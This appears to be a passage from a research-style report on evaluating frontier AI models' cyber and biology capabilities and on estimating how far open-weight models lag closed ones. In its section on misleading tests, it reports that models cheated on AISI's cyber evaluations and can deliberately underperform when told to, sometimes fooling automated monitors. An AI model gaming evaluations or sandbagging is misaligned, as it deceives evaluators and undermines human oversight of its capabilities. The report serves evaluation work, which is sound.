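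AISI published the results on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it was able to complete, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI saw the models form hypotheses about the protected systems, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's earlier ranges.

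The result needs several qualifications. A mistake in the router's settings let the models send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could skip the outer computers they were supposed to break into first. Nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. One set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

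Even so, Sol's failures suggest that the setup error did not make the range easy. Haigh thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, and he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). The $168 cost may be the most worrying number for open-model risk, because almost any criminal group could afford it if a downloadable model had these abilities.

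### Controlled studies with people

Zero Energy measured what models do on their own. For biological weapons, it is more urgent to know whether a model helps a person, because someone still has to handle the materials. The best evidence comes from randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who may use the model. Few of these trials exist, and they are slow and expensive.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a study run between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together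 resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and had them pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones.

The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The largest difference on a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

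With so few completions, the trial could not exclude a sizeable effect. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

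The weak result may not hold for more accurate models. The chat records showed that models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. SecureBio and RAND researchers later analysed the records and concluded that lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier (Homeland Security News Wire). Better chatbots might not do much about a lack of manual skill, but more accurate ones could remove the problem of wrong recommendations, so a trial of mid-2025 models is weak evidence about what an open model released in 2027 could do.

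Studies of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy on written questions and 47 with technical backgrounds on programming tasks. Across its eight sets of tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). A separate AISI study found that non-experts' odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high with a model as with the internet alone. For example, if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the group with models would have.

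However, people do not always elicit a model's full capabilities. Novices using models scored only 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about half of what the latest models score alone. Some of that gap may exist because the novices used older models. The rest would be due to poor elicitation, and could shrink as people gain experience or as models need less direction.

### Laboratories' thresholds as public alarms

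AI companies run similar tests on their own models and compare the results with their published thresholds. When a company announces that a model has reached a threshold, people who never read evaluation reports may hear about it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, "High" and "Critical". A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. It is High in cyber if it removes important obstacles to attacks at scale, for instance by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets. A model can reach Critical in cyber by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for High models, and during development as well for Critical ones.

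Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level specifies how well the company must protect the weights from theft and the model from misuse. In 2025, Anthropic required ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

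| Date | Model | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic activates ASL-3 protections because of weapons risks, chiefly biological |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI treats the model as High in biology and chemistry |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI treats the model as High in cyber |
| By December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI rates both Critical in cyber |

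The two biology announcements were precautions. Neither company had shown that its model would enable a novice to make a weapon, but they could no longer rule it out. The wet-lab trial began five weeks after Anthropic's announcement and found no significant benefit. It could not rule out a meaningful effect either, so it does not show that the announcements were false alarms. Officials should therefore read the announcements as "possibly dangerous" and look for evidence from people in laboratories.

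In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models might reach its High rating for cyber capability. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November (Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*). Two months after the warning, it announced the first model it rated High. There is also outside evidence for the Critical rating, because AISI said that the Zero Energy results supported it.

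The absence of an alarm is less informative, because each company writes its own thresholds and decides when a model has reached them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that its members also weigh the benefits to defenders. This is reasonable when a company can choose its customers, but those benefits do not reduce what an attacker could do with an equivalent open-weight model. A company may also have no threshold for the relevant capability. Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities in 2025, and the clearest public signal about its Mythos Preview model was the company's decision to limit access to selected defenders under Project Glasswing.

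### How tests mislead

The best-documented way to underestimate a model is to give it too small a token budget. A model working on a long task uses tokens to plan, try things and correct mistakes, and if the evaluator stops it early, the attempt counts as a failure. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The larger runs cost about $10 each on average, but an evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at each, which multiplies the cost. No model finished "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 25 million would have missed all of Mythos Preview's successes.

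Small budgets also understate the speed of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI reported in *More compute, more capability* that the time horizon of the leading models was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year, the growth trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the horizon doubled every four months at the smaller budget, it would double every two and a half months at the larger one. But extra tokens do not help on every task. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

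Poor tools have a similar effect. A scaffold is the software that lets a model run commands, store notes and divide up its work. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving one for a leading model and raised the model's success rate on cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. With the better scaffold, the model also reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the tokens it needed with a basic one, and attackers can make the same improvements.

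A test can also become too easy to measure a model's limits. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow set on every attempt, even with the small budget, so AISI could no longer estimate how long a task would have to be for the model to fail. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* likewise found scores on capture-the-flag tests close to the maximum. A perfect score can also overstate how well a model does on new material. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the browser-attack test, but 39% on a version built from flaws found in the previous three months, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the software company noze. Such tests are still useful for tracking open models that score below the maximum.

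Other flaws make models look more dangerous than they are. "The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a clumsy attack that a security team would quickly stop can get full marks. Zero Energy only partly corrects this. Models may also cheat by getting credit for a task without solving it as intended. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to read the record of each successful run before counting the run as a success.

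A model could also deliberately do badly on a test. AISI has shown that models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. As of late 2025, AISI had not caught a model doing so unprompted during a test.

These errors do not cancel out neatly. A test range without defenders may exaggerate the threat to a large bank, while a small token budget understates the threat to a local clinic. Evaluators should therefore report the token budget, tools, defences and number of attempts with each result, as well as whether performance was still rising when the test stopped. If it was, the score is a lower bound.

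### Early access to unreleased models

Testing time is part of the reporting delay, so each week of access before a closed model's release gives officials another week of warning. Suppose a test takes four weeks and open models are four months behind closed ones. If testing starts on release day, officials get the result about three months before open models catch up. If the developer lets evaluators start six weeks before release, officials get it about four and a half months before.

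Developers grant this access voluntarily. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. OpenAI described its agreements with both institutes in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), and gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent. Cooperation also improves the tests, because a developer can supply a version of the model without safeguards so that evaluators don't have to find a jailbreak.

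Early access to a model gives some people more warning than others. According to OpenAI, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The public saw the Zero Energy results two weeks after the model went on sale (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*), but the British prime minister received them before the public did. Hospitals and software companies, which would have to fix their own systems, generally have to wait for publication.

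An early result can also become outdated when the model changes. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" twice as often as the version AISI tested first, although both had the same name. Evaluators who test a model before release therefore need to repeat at least their most important tests on later versions.

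## How the lag is calculated

To judge how soon people may be able to download a capability that a closed model already has, evaluators look at how long open models took to match earlier closed ones. For a capability level *c*, the lag is

*L*(*c*) = date of the first open model to reach *c* − date of the first closed model to reach *c*.

For example, OpenAI's closed model o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, crossed several score levels on various benchmarks. DeepSeek's open model R1 crossed some of the same levels on 20 January 2025. The lag at those levels was 130 days, or about 4.3 months, according to *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyses 17 benchmarks.

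Calculating the lag is difficult because it requires putting models that took different tests on one scale and deciding when an open model has reached a closed model's level.

### Converting points into months

The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines for closed and open models on a chart of scores over time, and the capability gap is the vertical distance. Epoch AI calculated both in October 2025, averaging the lag over scores and the capability gap over dates.

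The closed frontier is the highest score that any closed model has reached so far. If it rises at a steady rate,

lag in months ≈ gap in points ÷ points the closed frontier gains per month.

The first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year, or about 1.2 a month, according to a later analysis by Epoch AI. Open models were 8 points behind on average in the first five months of 2026, a lag of about seven months at that rate. Among models without reasoning, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year, and at that rate the same gap would be a lag of 16 months.

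When Epoch AI measured the lag directly over the same five months, it got six months if an open model had to outscore the closed one, and four months if a near-tie was enough. The conversion is therefore a useful check, but it works badly after a jump, because one exceptional closed model can double the gap before open developers have had time to respond.

Time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, need a different conversion. Evaluators multiply the number of doublings between two models by the doubling time. If the best closed model can complete eight-hour tasks and the best open model two-hour tasks, the gap is two doublings. That puts open models 9.4 months behind at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, or 16 months behind at its earlier estimate of eight months.

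### Item response theory

A percentage score on one benchmark is a poor measure of capability. Models soon reach the top of easy benchmarks, and evaluators rarely run every model on every test. CAISI addresses this with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams.

CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and

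probability that model *i* solves task *j* = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is higher by 1, and 88% of the time when it is higher by 2. Statisticians call this a one-parameter model because tasks differ only in their difficulty.

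CAISI can't observe abilities or difficulties directly, so it estimates them by finding the values of θ and δ that best fit a table of models' results on tasks. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. CAISI can compare two models that took different tests, as long as results from other models link those tests. For its overall comparison of GLM-5.2 with other models, CAISI used 35 models and 15 benchmarks.

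The probability depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero point and units can be chosen freely. CAISI chose units in which a 400-point increase in ability multiplies a model's odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. If a model solves a task 20% of the time, its odds are 1 to 4. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 4 and solves the task 71% of the time.

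In May 2026, CAISI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and the open DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old, so closed models had gained those 460 points at roughly 58 a month. At that rate, the statistical uncertainty in V4 Pro's score, 28 points either way, changes the estimated lag by only half a month. The choice of tests affects the estimate far more. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro matched closed models that were about two months old.

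The lag also depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains, so mathematics, where V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 96% on every test, counted as much as cyber, where V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber when it assessed GLM-5.2.

CAISI's trend lines compare American models with Chinese ones. This gives similar results to comparing closed models with open ones as long as the best American models are closed and the best Chinese models are open. But Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through an API. A strong Chinese model released that way would narrow the gap between the two countries even though nobody could download its weights.

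### How the ECI is built

The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. It combines 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The slope, which CAISI's model does not have, describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. For example, the machine-learning test WeirdML and the reasoning test ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it goes from 25% to 72%.

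Epoch builds the index in three steps.

1. *Select the models.* A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. Scores near either end do little to separate one model from another.
2. *Fit the values.* Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It uses Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each, and publishes the average with a 90% interval.
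3. *Set the scale.* Epoch stretches the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The fit uses no release dates, as Ho and colleagues point out, so the steady rise in scores over time is a finding rather than an assumption. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a 10-point gain should mean the same anywhere on the scale. But the zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than a score of 130.

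A model's score can shift when Epoch AI adds new results, even if the model has not changed. GPT-5.5 Pro led the open Kimi K2.6 by 7.8 points in the data behind Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate, and by 10.7 points in the data Epoch AI used on 1 September. At 14 points a year, that 2.9-point increase adds about two and a half months to the lag.

Epoch AI has a separate Cyber ECI for cyber risks, which it used for one of the lag estimates on its *Open-weight models* page.

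### A worked example

The models, dates and scores in this table are invented. It is now month 20, and an agency has set its danger threshold at 120 points.

| Month of release | Model | Access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | Closed | 100 |
| 4 | B | Closed | 108 |
| 6 | P | Open | 100 |
| 8 | C | Closed | 116 |
| 11 | Q | Open | 108 |
| 12 | D | Closed | 124 |
| 15 | R | Open | 116 |
| 16 | E | Closed | 132 |

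Someone who asks how far behind open models are could get any of four answers:

- **(a) The lag looking back from the newest open model.** R reached 116 points in month 15, and C had reached them in month 8. The lag is 7 months.
- **(b) The time the best closed model has gone unmatched.** E came out in month 16, and no open model has reached 132 points. The wait so far is 4 months.
- **(c) The gap in points.** E is 16 points ahead of R. The closed frontier rose by 32 points in 16 months, or 2 a month, so the gap converts to 8 months.
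- **(d) The lag at the danger threshold.** D was the first closed model to reach 120 points, in month 12. No open model has done so, and the lag will therefore be at least 8 months.

The agency needs the last answer, the only one without a definite value. If it had set its threshold at 105 points, the lag would be known to be 7 months, because B passed that level in month 4 and Q in month 11.

### Capabilities that no open model has matched

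Looking back from R, the lag is 7 months, and it depends only on a wait that has ended. D has already gone unmatched for longer than A, B or C did, but the lag looking back from R would be 7 months even if no open model ever matched D.

In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, matching GPT-5.4, a closed model that was 3.4 months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) therefore calculates a lag of 3.4 months. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and that lag doesn't measure how long open developers will need to gain the other nine points.

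*How far behind are open models* distinguishes two ways of dating a lag. The backward-looking method assigns the lag to the open model's release date, and the forward-looking method assigns it to the closed model's. The analysis uses the backward-looking method because it allows a fair comparison between the present and the past. This method counts a lag only once an open model has caught up, so lags still running today don't distort the trend. Officials who have just learned of a dangerous closed model need the forward-looking lag, which nobody knows until an open model catches up.

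Survival analysis can use the unfinished waits. Medical researchers apply it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study: they don't know how long those patients will live, but they know it is longer than the study has lasted. In the invented example, three waits ended after 6, 7 and 7 months, while two are still running after 4 and 8 months. The standard Kaplan–Meier method goes through them in order of length:

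- At 6 months, four waits had lasted that long and one ended. The estimated share still running falls to 3/4.
- At 7 months, three waits were left and two ended. The share falls to 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4.

The survival method therefore estimates that a quarter of waits last longer than 7 months, whereas the finished waits alone would suggest that none do. It puts the average wait at 7.0 months or more, compared with 6.7 months for the finished waits. Treating the unfinished waits as if they had ended today would underestimate the average even more, at 6.4 months.

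The error can be much larger when more of the waits are unfinished. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code (2026)* examined how long lines of code last before programmers remove them. Three-quarters of the lines in its sample were still in place when the data ended. One feature predicted a line's lifetime in an analysis of the removed lines alone, while six did in a survival model that used all the lines.

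Survival methods assume that the unfinished waits will turn out like the finished ones, which may be false if the latest closed model made an unusual jump. A single open release can also end several waits at once, so five waits provide less evidence than five independent cases would.

### Choices that change the answer

The lag looking back from R was 7 months. Other reasonable rules give different results from the same invented data. Suppose R's developer announced it in month 14 and published the weights in month 15.

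| Rule | Calculation | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Use the date of R's weights | 15 − 8 | 7 |
| Use the date of R's announcement | 14 − 8 | 6 |
| Count R as level with D, because the difference is within the margin of error | 15 − 12 | 3 |
| Average the lags of P, Q and R | (6 + 7 + 7) ÷ 3 | 6.7 |

The lag should be measured to the date an open model's weights are released, because its developer can still control access until then. The weights often follow soon after the model's launch. For Kimi K3, the gap was due to be 11 days at most, according to UK AISI and CAISI. The gap between announcement and release can be larger for closed models. Epoch AI lists a publication date of 20 December 2024 for OpenAI's o3 but a release date of 16 April 2025 for the version it scored. Measuring the lag from the December date would add almost four months.

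In its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up with a closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. Under a similar rule in 2025, Epoch counted DeepSeek-V2, with a score of 125, as having matched GPT-4, with 126. The less evaluators know about an open model, the wider its margin of error and the sooner it counts as a match. For a warning, counting a match too early is safer than counting it too late.

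With strict matching, however, a small difference in score can change the lag by months, because closed models are released at intervals. If R had scored 117 instead of 116, the first closed model at its level would have been D instead of C, and the lag would have been 3 months instead of 7.

The calculated lag depends on whether it is based on the average open model or the best one. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The average is 135 days, but an attacker can download the better model. So yaroslavvb counts only open models that beat every earlier open model, which leaves 23 of 324.

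Epoch's May estimate averages the lag over time. For each day, it takes the best open model and counts back to the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. In the invented example, closed models moved past R's level when D came out in month 12, so the lag is 3 months on the day of R's release and grows to 8 months by month 20 because no better open model has appeared. The average over that period is 5.5 months. A long pause between open releases increases this average but does not affect the lag looking back from R.

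The formula uses the first model to reach a level, but evaluators may not have tested that model. *How far behind are open models* rejects a result if including an untested model's score would probably have changed it much. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements, and the human researchers overruled some of them. The first model to reach a level is also more likely than others to have scored well by luck. Most benchmarks include more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances of an early lucky score, which can make the lag look longer than it is.

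### From lag to warning time

AISI describes the lag as a "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models. For everyone else, the reporting delay shortens it, though evaluators' early access can make up some of the loss. Let *d* be the time from the start of testing until the results reach decision-makers, including any review, and let *a* be the time evaluators had the model before its release. If testing starts as soon as evaluators get the model,

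warning time = *L* − *d* + *a*.

Suppose that evaluators received model C in month 7, one month before its release, and that testing and reporting took three months. Officials heard the result in month 10. R's weights came out in month 15, seven months after C's release, so the warning time was 7 − 3 + 1 = 5 months. If the time for testing and reporting (*d*) minus the period of early access (*a*) is longer than the lag, the result arrives after the weights are public.

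CAISI's evaluations of open models suggest realistic values for *d*. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro one week after the model's release. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated three weeks after that model's release, but it appeared on the website of NIST (2026), the standards institute that houses CAISI, only a month after the release. With a lag of four months and no early access, a one-week delay would use up about 6% of the lag, and a one-month delay about 25%.

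This formula uses the forward-looking lag, so officials have to rely on an estimate until an open model matches the closed one. With the same testing schedule, they would have heard about model D in month 14. If they had assumed that the 7-month lag from C to R would repeat, they would have expected an open match in month 19 and planned for five months of warning. By month 20 they would have had six months of warning and still not known when it would end.

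## Estimates of the lag in general capability

A submission to NTIA in 2024 put the lag at 1.5 years, and later that year Epoch AI estimated it at about one year. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 are lower, mostly between two and ten months. They differ by a factor of two or more, largely because researchers use different tests and measure the lag from different starting points.

### The main estimates

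Several estimates appeared in May 2026. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. *How far behind are open models* (Ihle, 2026), an analysis of 17 benchmarks, came out on 28 May, and Epoch AI published its update on 29 May.

In September, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, fitted trend lines to METR's time horizons, according to Tom's Hardware (*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to pass the first leading closed model of each era.

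Raschka's tracker uses a frozen early version of an Artificial Analysis index, because the company often changes the tests in its main index. For each open model, Raschka finds the date the weights were released and looks for an earlier public closed model that scored at least as high. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day of its release. The tracker's figure of 93 days for 3 December includes the time since that release.

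| Published | Source | Data | Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Average over score levels | 3.5 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| December 2025 | AISI | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Wait for the first open model to match a closed one | 4 |
| December 2025 | AISI | METR time horizons | Same | Up to 8 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | 16 benchmarks in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro against earlier US models | 8 |
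| May 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | 8 private and 9 public benchmarks | Wait at each score level that an open model newly reaches | 8–10 private, 4–6 public |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, January to May 2026 | Average over days | 4 (6 if near-ties don't count) |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Four tests of AI agents | Time to pass two early closed models of the current era | 4.8 and 6 |
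| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | METR time horizons | Distance between fitted trends | 4.4 |
| December 2026 | Raschka, in HeadTopics | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, version 1 | Age of the matched closed model on release day | 2.1 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) to 5.8 (Amazon Ergo) |

The estimated lag fell from a year to three or four months partly because researchers used different methods. Epoch AI's October 2025 average covers 2023 and 2024, years for which other researchers had found a lag of a year or more. The average also includes some long lags, such as the roughly 14 months DeepSeek-V2 took to catch up with GPT-4.

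### One model, several lags

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. CAISI estimated that it was eight months behind the frontier, while Epoch AI's average lag for January to May, a period that includes the release, was four months. This difference does not necessarily mean that the organisations disagreed about how good open models were, because CAISI's figure is for one model and Epoch AI's is an average over five months.

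CAISI and Epoch AI rated the open models of that spring at about the same level. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5. Epoch AI gave 151.6 points to Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days before V4 Pro, and 150 to GPT-5. The two open models also scored close to each other on a third scale, where Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put K2.6 at 54 and V4 Pro at 52.

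Much of the disagreement is about when to start counting. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, so Epoch AI's own scores imply that open models took more than eight months to reach its level, which matches CAISI's figure. But Epoch AI measures the lag from the last day when no closed model was clearly better than the best open one. Closed models had passed K2.6's score by 18 November 2025, five months before K2.6 came out, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro (153.5 points). K2.6's score is also uncertain (its interval is 148 to 159 points), so even Gemini 3 Pro may count as a near-tie under Epoch AI's rule, which would make the starting date later still.

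An agency that had set its danger threshold at GPT-5's level would have had eight months before an open model crossed it. If the threshold had been one or two points higher, the lag could have been as short as five months, because the first closed model to cross it came out later.

The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests, as the two-month lag on DeepSeek's own selection of benchmarks showed. CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results. Two of them, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, and a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, were held out, so developers should not have had access to the questions. The next table compares V4 Pro with two closed models.

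| Test | Held out? | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | No | 97% | 92% | 90% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | No | 90% | 91% | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | No | 74% | 79% | 73% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | No | 32% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | Yes | 44% | 60% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Yes | 46% | 63% | No result |

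V4 Pro's scores don't establish whether DeepSeek tuned it to public tests. It beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics but trailed it by 16 and 17 percentage points on the held-out tests, as one would expect if DeepSeek had trained it on the public questions or similar ones. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, has almost the same pattern of scores. It too did nearly as well as Opus 4.6 on the public software test and much worse on PortBench, which may just be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on the cyber test, which was not held out.

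### Public and private benchmarks

*How far behind are open models* reports about 110 comparisons between open and closed models. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders cannot download, and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. On both types of benchmark, the lag fell until early 2025 and then rose.

One possible reason for the difference is contamination, which happens when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. The model can then score well by reproducing memorized answers. The effect is strongest on public tests, and it shortens the measured lag if open developers filter their data less carefully than closed ones.

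Developers can also tune a model to a known test without using its questions, by building practice tasks that resemble the test and training the model on them. The newsletter Interconnects describes a market in such tasks, in which leading American laboratories pay very large sums for new ones and laboratories behind them, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. This training does teach a model something, but the improvement may not carry over to work that no benchmark covers.

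A third explanation is that the private tests measure different things. The public group includes school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, while the private group includes research mathematics, unfamiliar machine-learning problems and METR's long tasks. All three benchmarks in the "reasoning" category, which has the largest lag, are private. There are too few benchmarks to tell how much of the lag comes from secrecy and how much from the type of task. AISI faced the same difficulty when it found a lag of four months on the Artificial Analysis index and up to eight months on METR's tasks. It suggested that developers behind the frontier might optimise more for popular benchmarks, or that open models might struggle more with long tasks.

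Mozilla's result complicates both explanations because it shows a lag of only 4.4 months on METR's tasks, even though they are long and private. AISI's figure was an upper bound from nine months earlier. It depended on when METR tested an open model that was good enough, so gaps in testing make the lag look longer. Mozilla's fitted lines smooth over such gaps, but they assume that progress was steady.

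Flaws in the data push the result both ways. Four of the nine public benchmarks rely largely on scores submitted by developers or other contributors, sometimes from tests run under different conditions. Two private benchmarks may expose their questions to closed developers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, and closed developers receive ARC's questions through their APIs whenever somebody tests their models. Either kind of access could raise closed models' scores and exaggerate the lag. Evaluators who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score. Faulty hosting probably doesn't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and first checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond.

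DeepSeek-R1's 4.3-month lag behind o1-preview also depended on the tests used. On the four tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for that era, open models took 8.5 months to catch up, with an improved version of R1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, a private machine-learning test, open models had still not caught up with the o1 generation after 11 months.

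Open models seem to stay closest to closed ones in coding. Interconnects expects this to continue, because GitHub holds a lot of public code and a computer can check whether a program works. The cloud company Doubleword examined 18 measures from Artificial Analysis in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. The lag fell from 15 months to one or two on the coding index, but rose moderately on most of the other measures. Results vary in more practical work. Kimi K3 came within three points of the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index but ranked only tenth on the Vals Index, which tests AI agents on professional tasks (@IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*).

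The private benchmarks are probably the better guide to dangerous capabilities, since someone planning an attack needs a model that can handle unfamiliar problems. The 17-benchmark analysis offers a speculative argument that the lag is longer on real work than on private tests, because large closed developers have more varied data and more customer feedback. But for an agency preparing defences, overestimating the lag is worse than underestimating it, so it would be safer to plan for four months and treat a longer lag as extra time.

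### Whether the lag is shrinking

The lag shrank until about January 2025, and there has been no clear trend since. AISI found that it narrowed for a year and a half up to that month, and that its direction since then has depended on the test. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the lag was smallest when DeepSeek-R1 was released, also in January 2025. Mozilla's figures similarly show closed models' capability lead falling from 8.04 percentage points in January 2024 to 0.5 in August 2024 and almost nothing in February 2025, then returning to 3.3 points by July 2026 (Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*).

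Epoch AI's two estimates of the lag are too uncertain to show whether it grew, shrank or stayed the same. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the lag as "widening slightly" between October 2025 and May 2026, from 3.5 months (interval 1.1 to 5.3) to 4 months. The gap in points rose from 7 (interval 0 to 14) to 8 (7 to 11). Epoch AI also changed its method between the two estimates, and the second covers five months, while the first covers almost three years.

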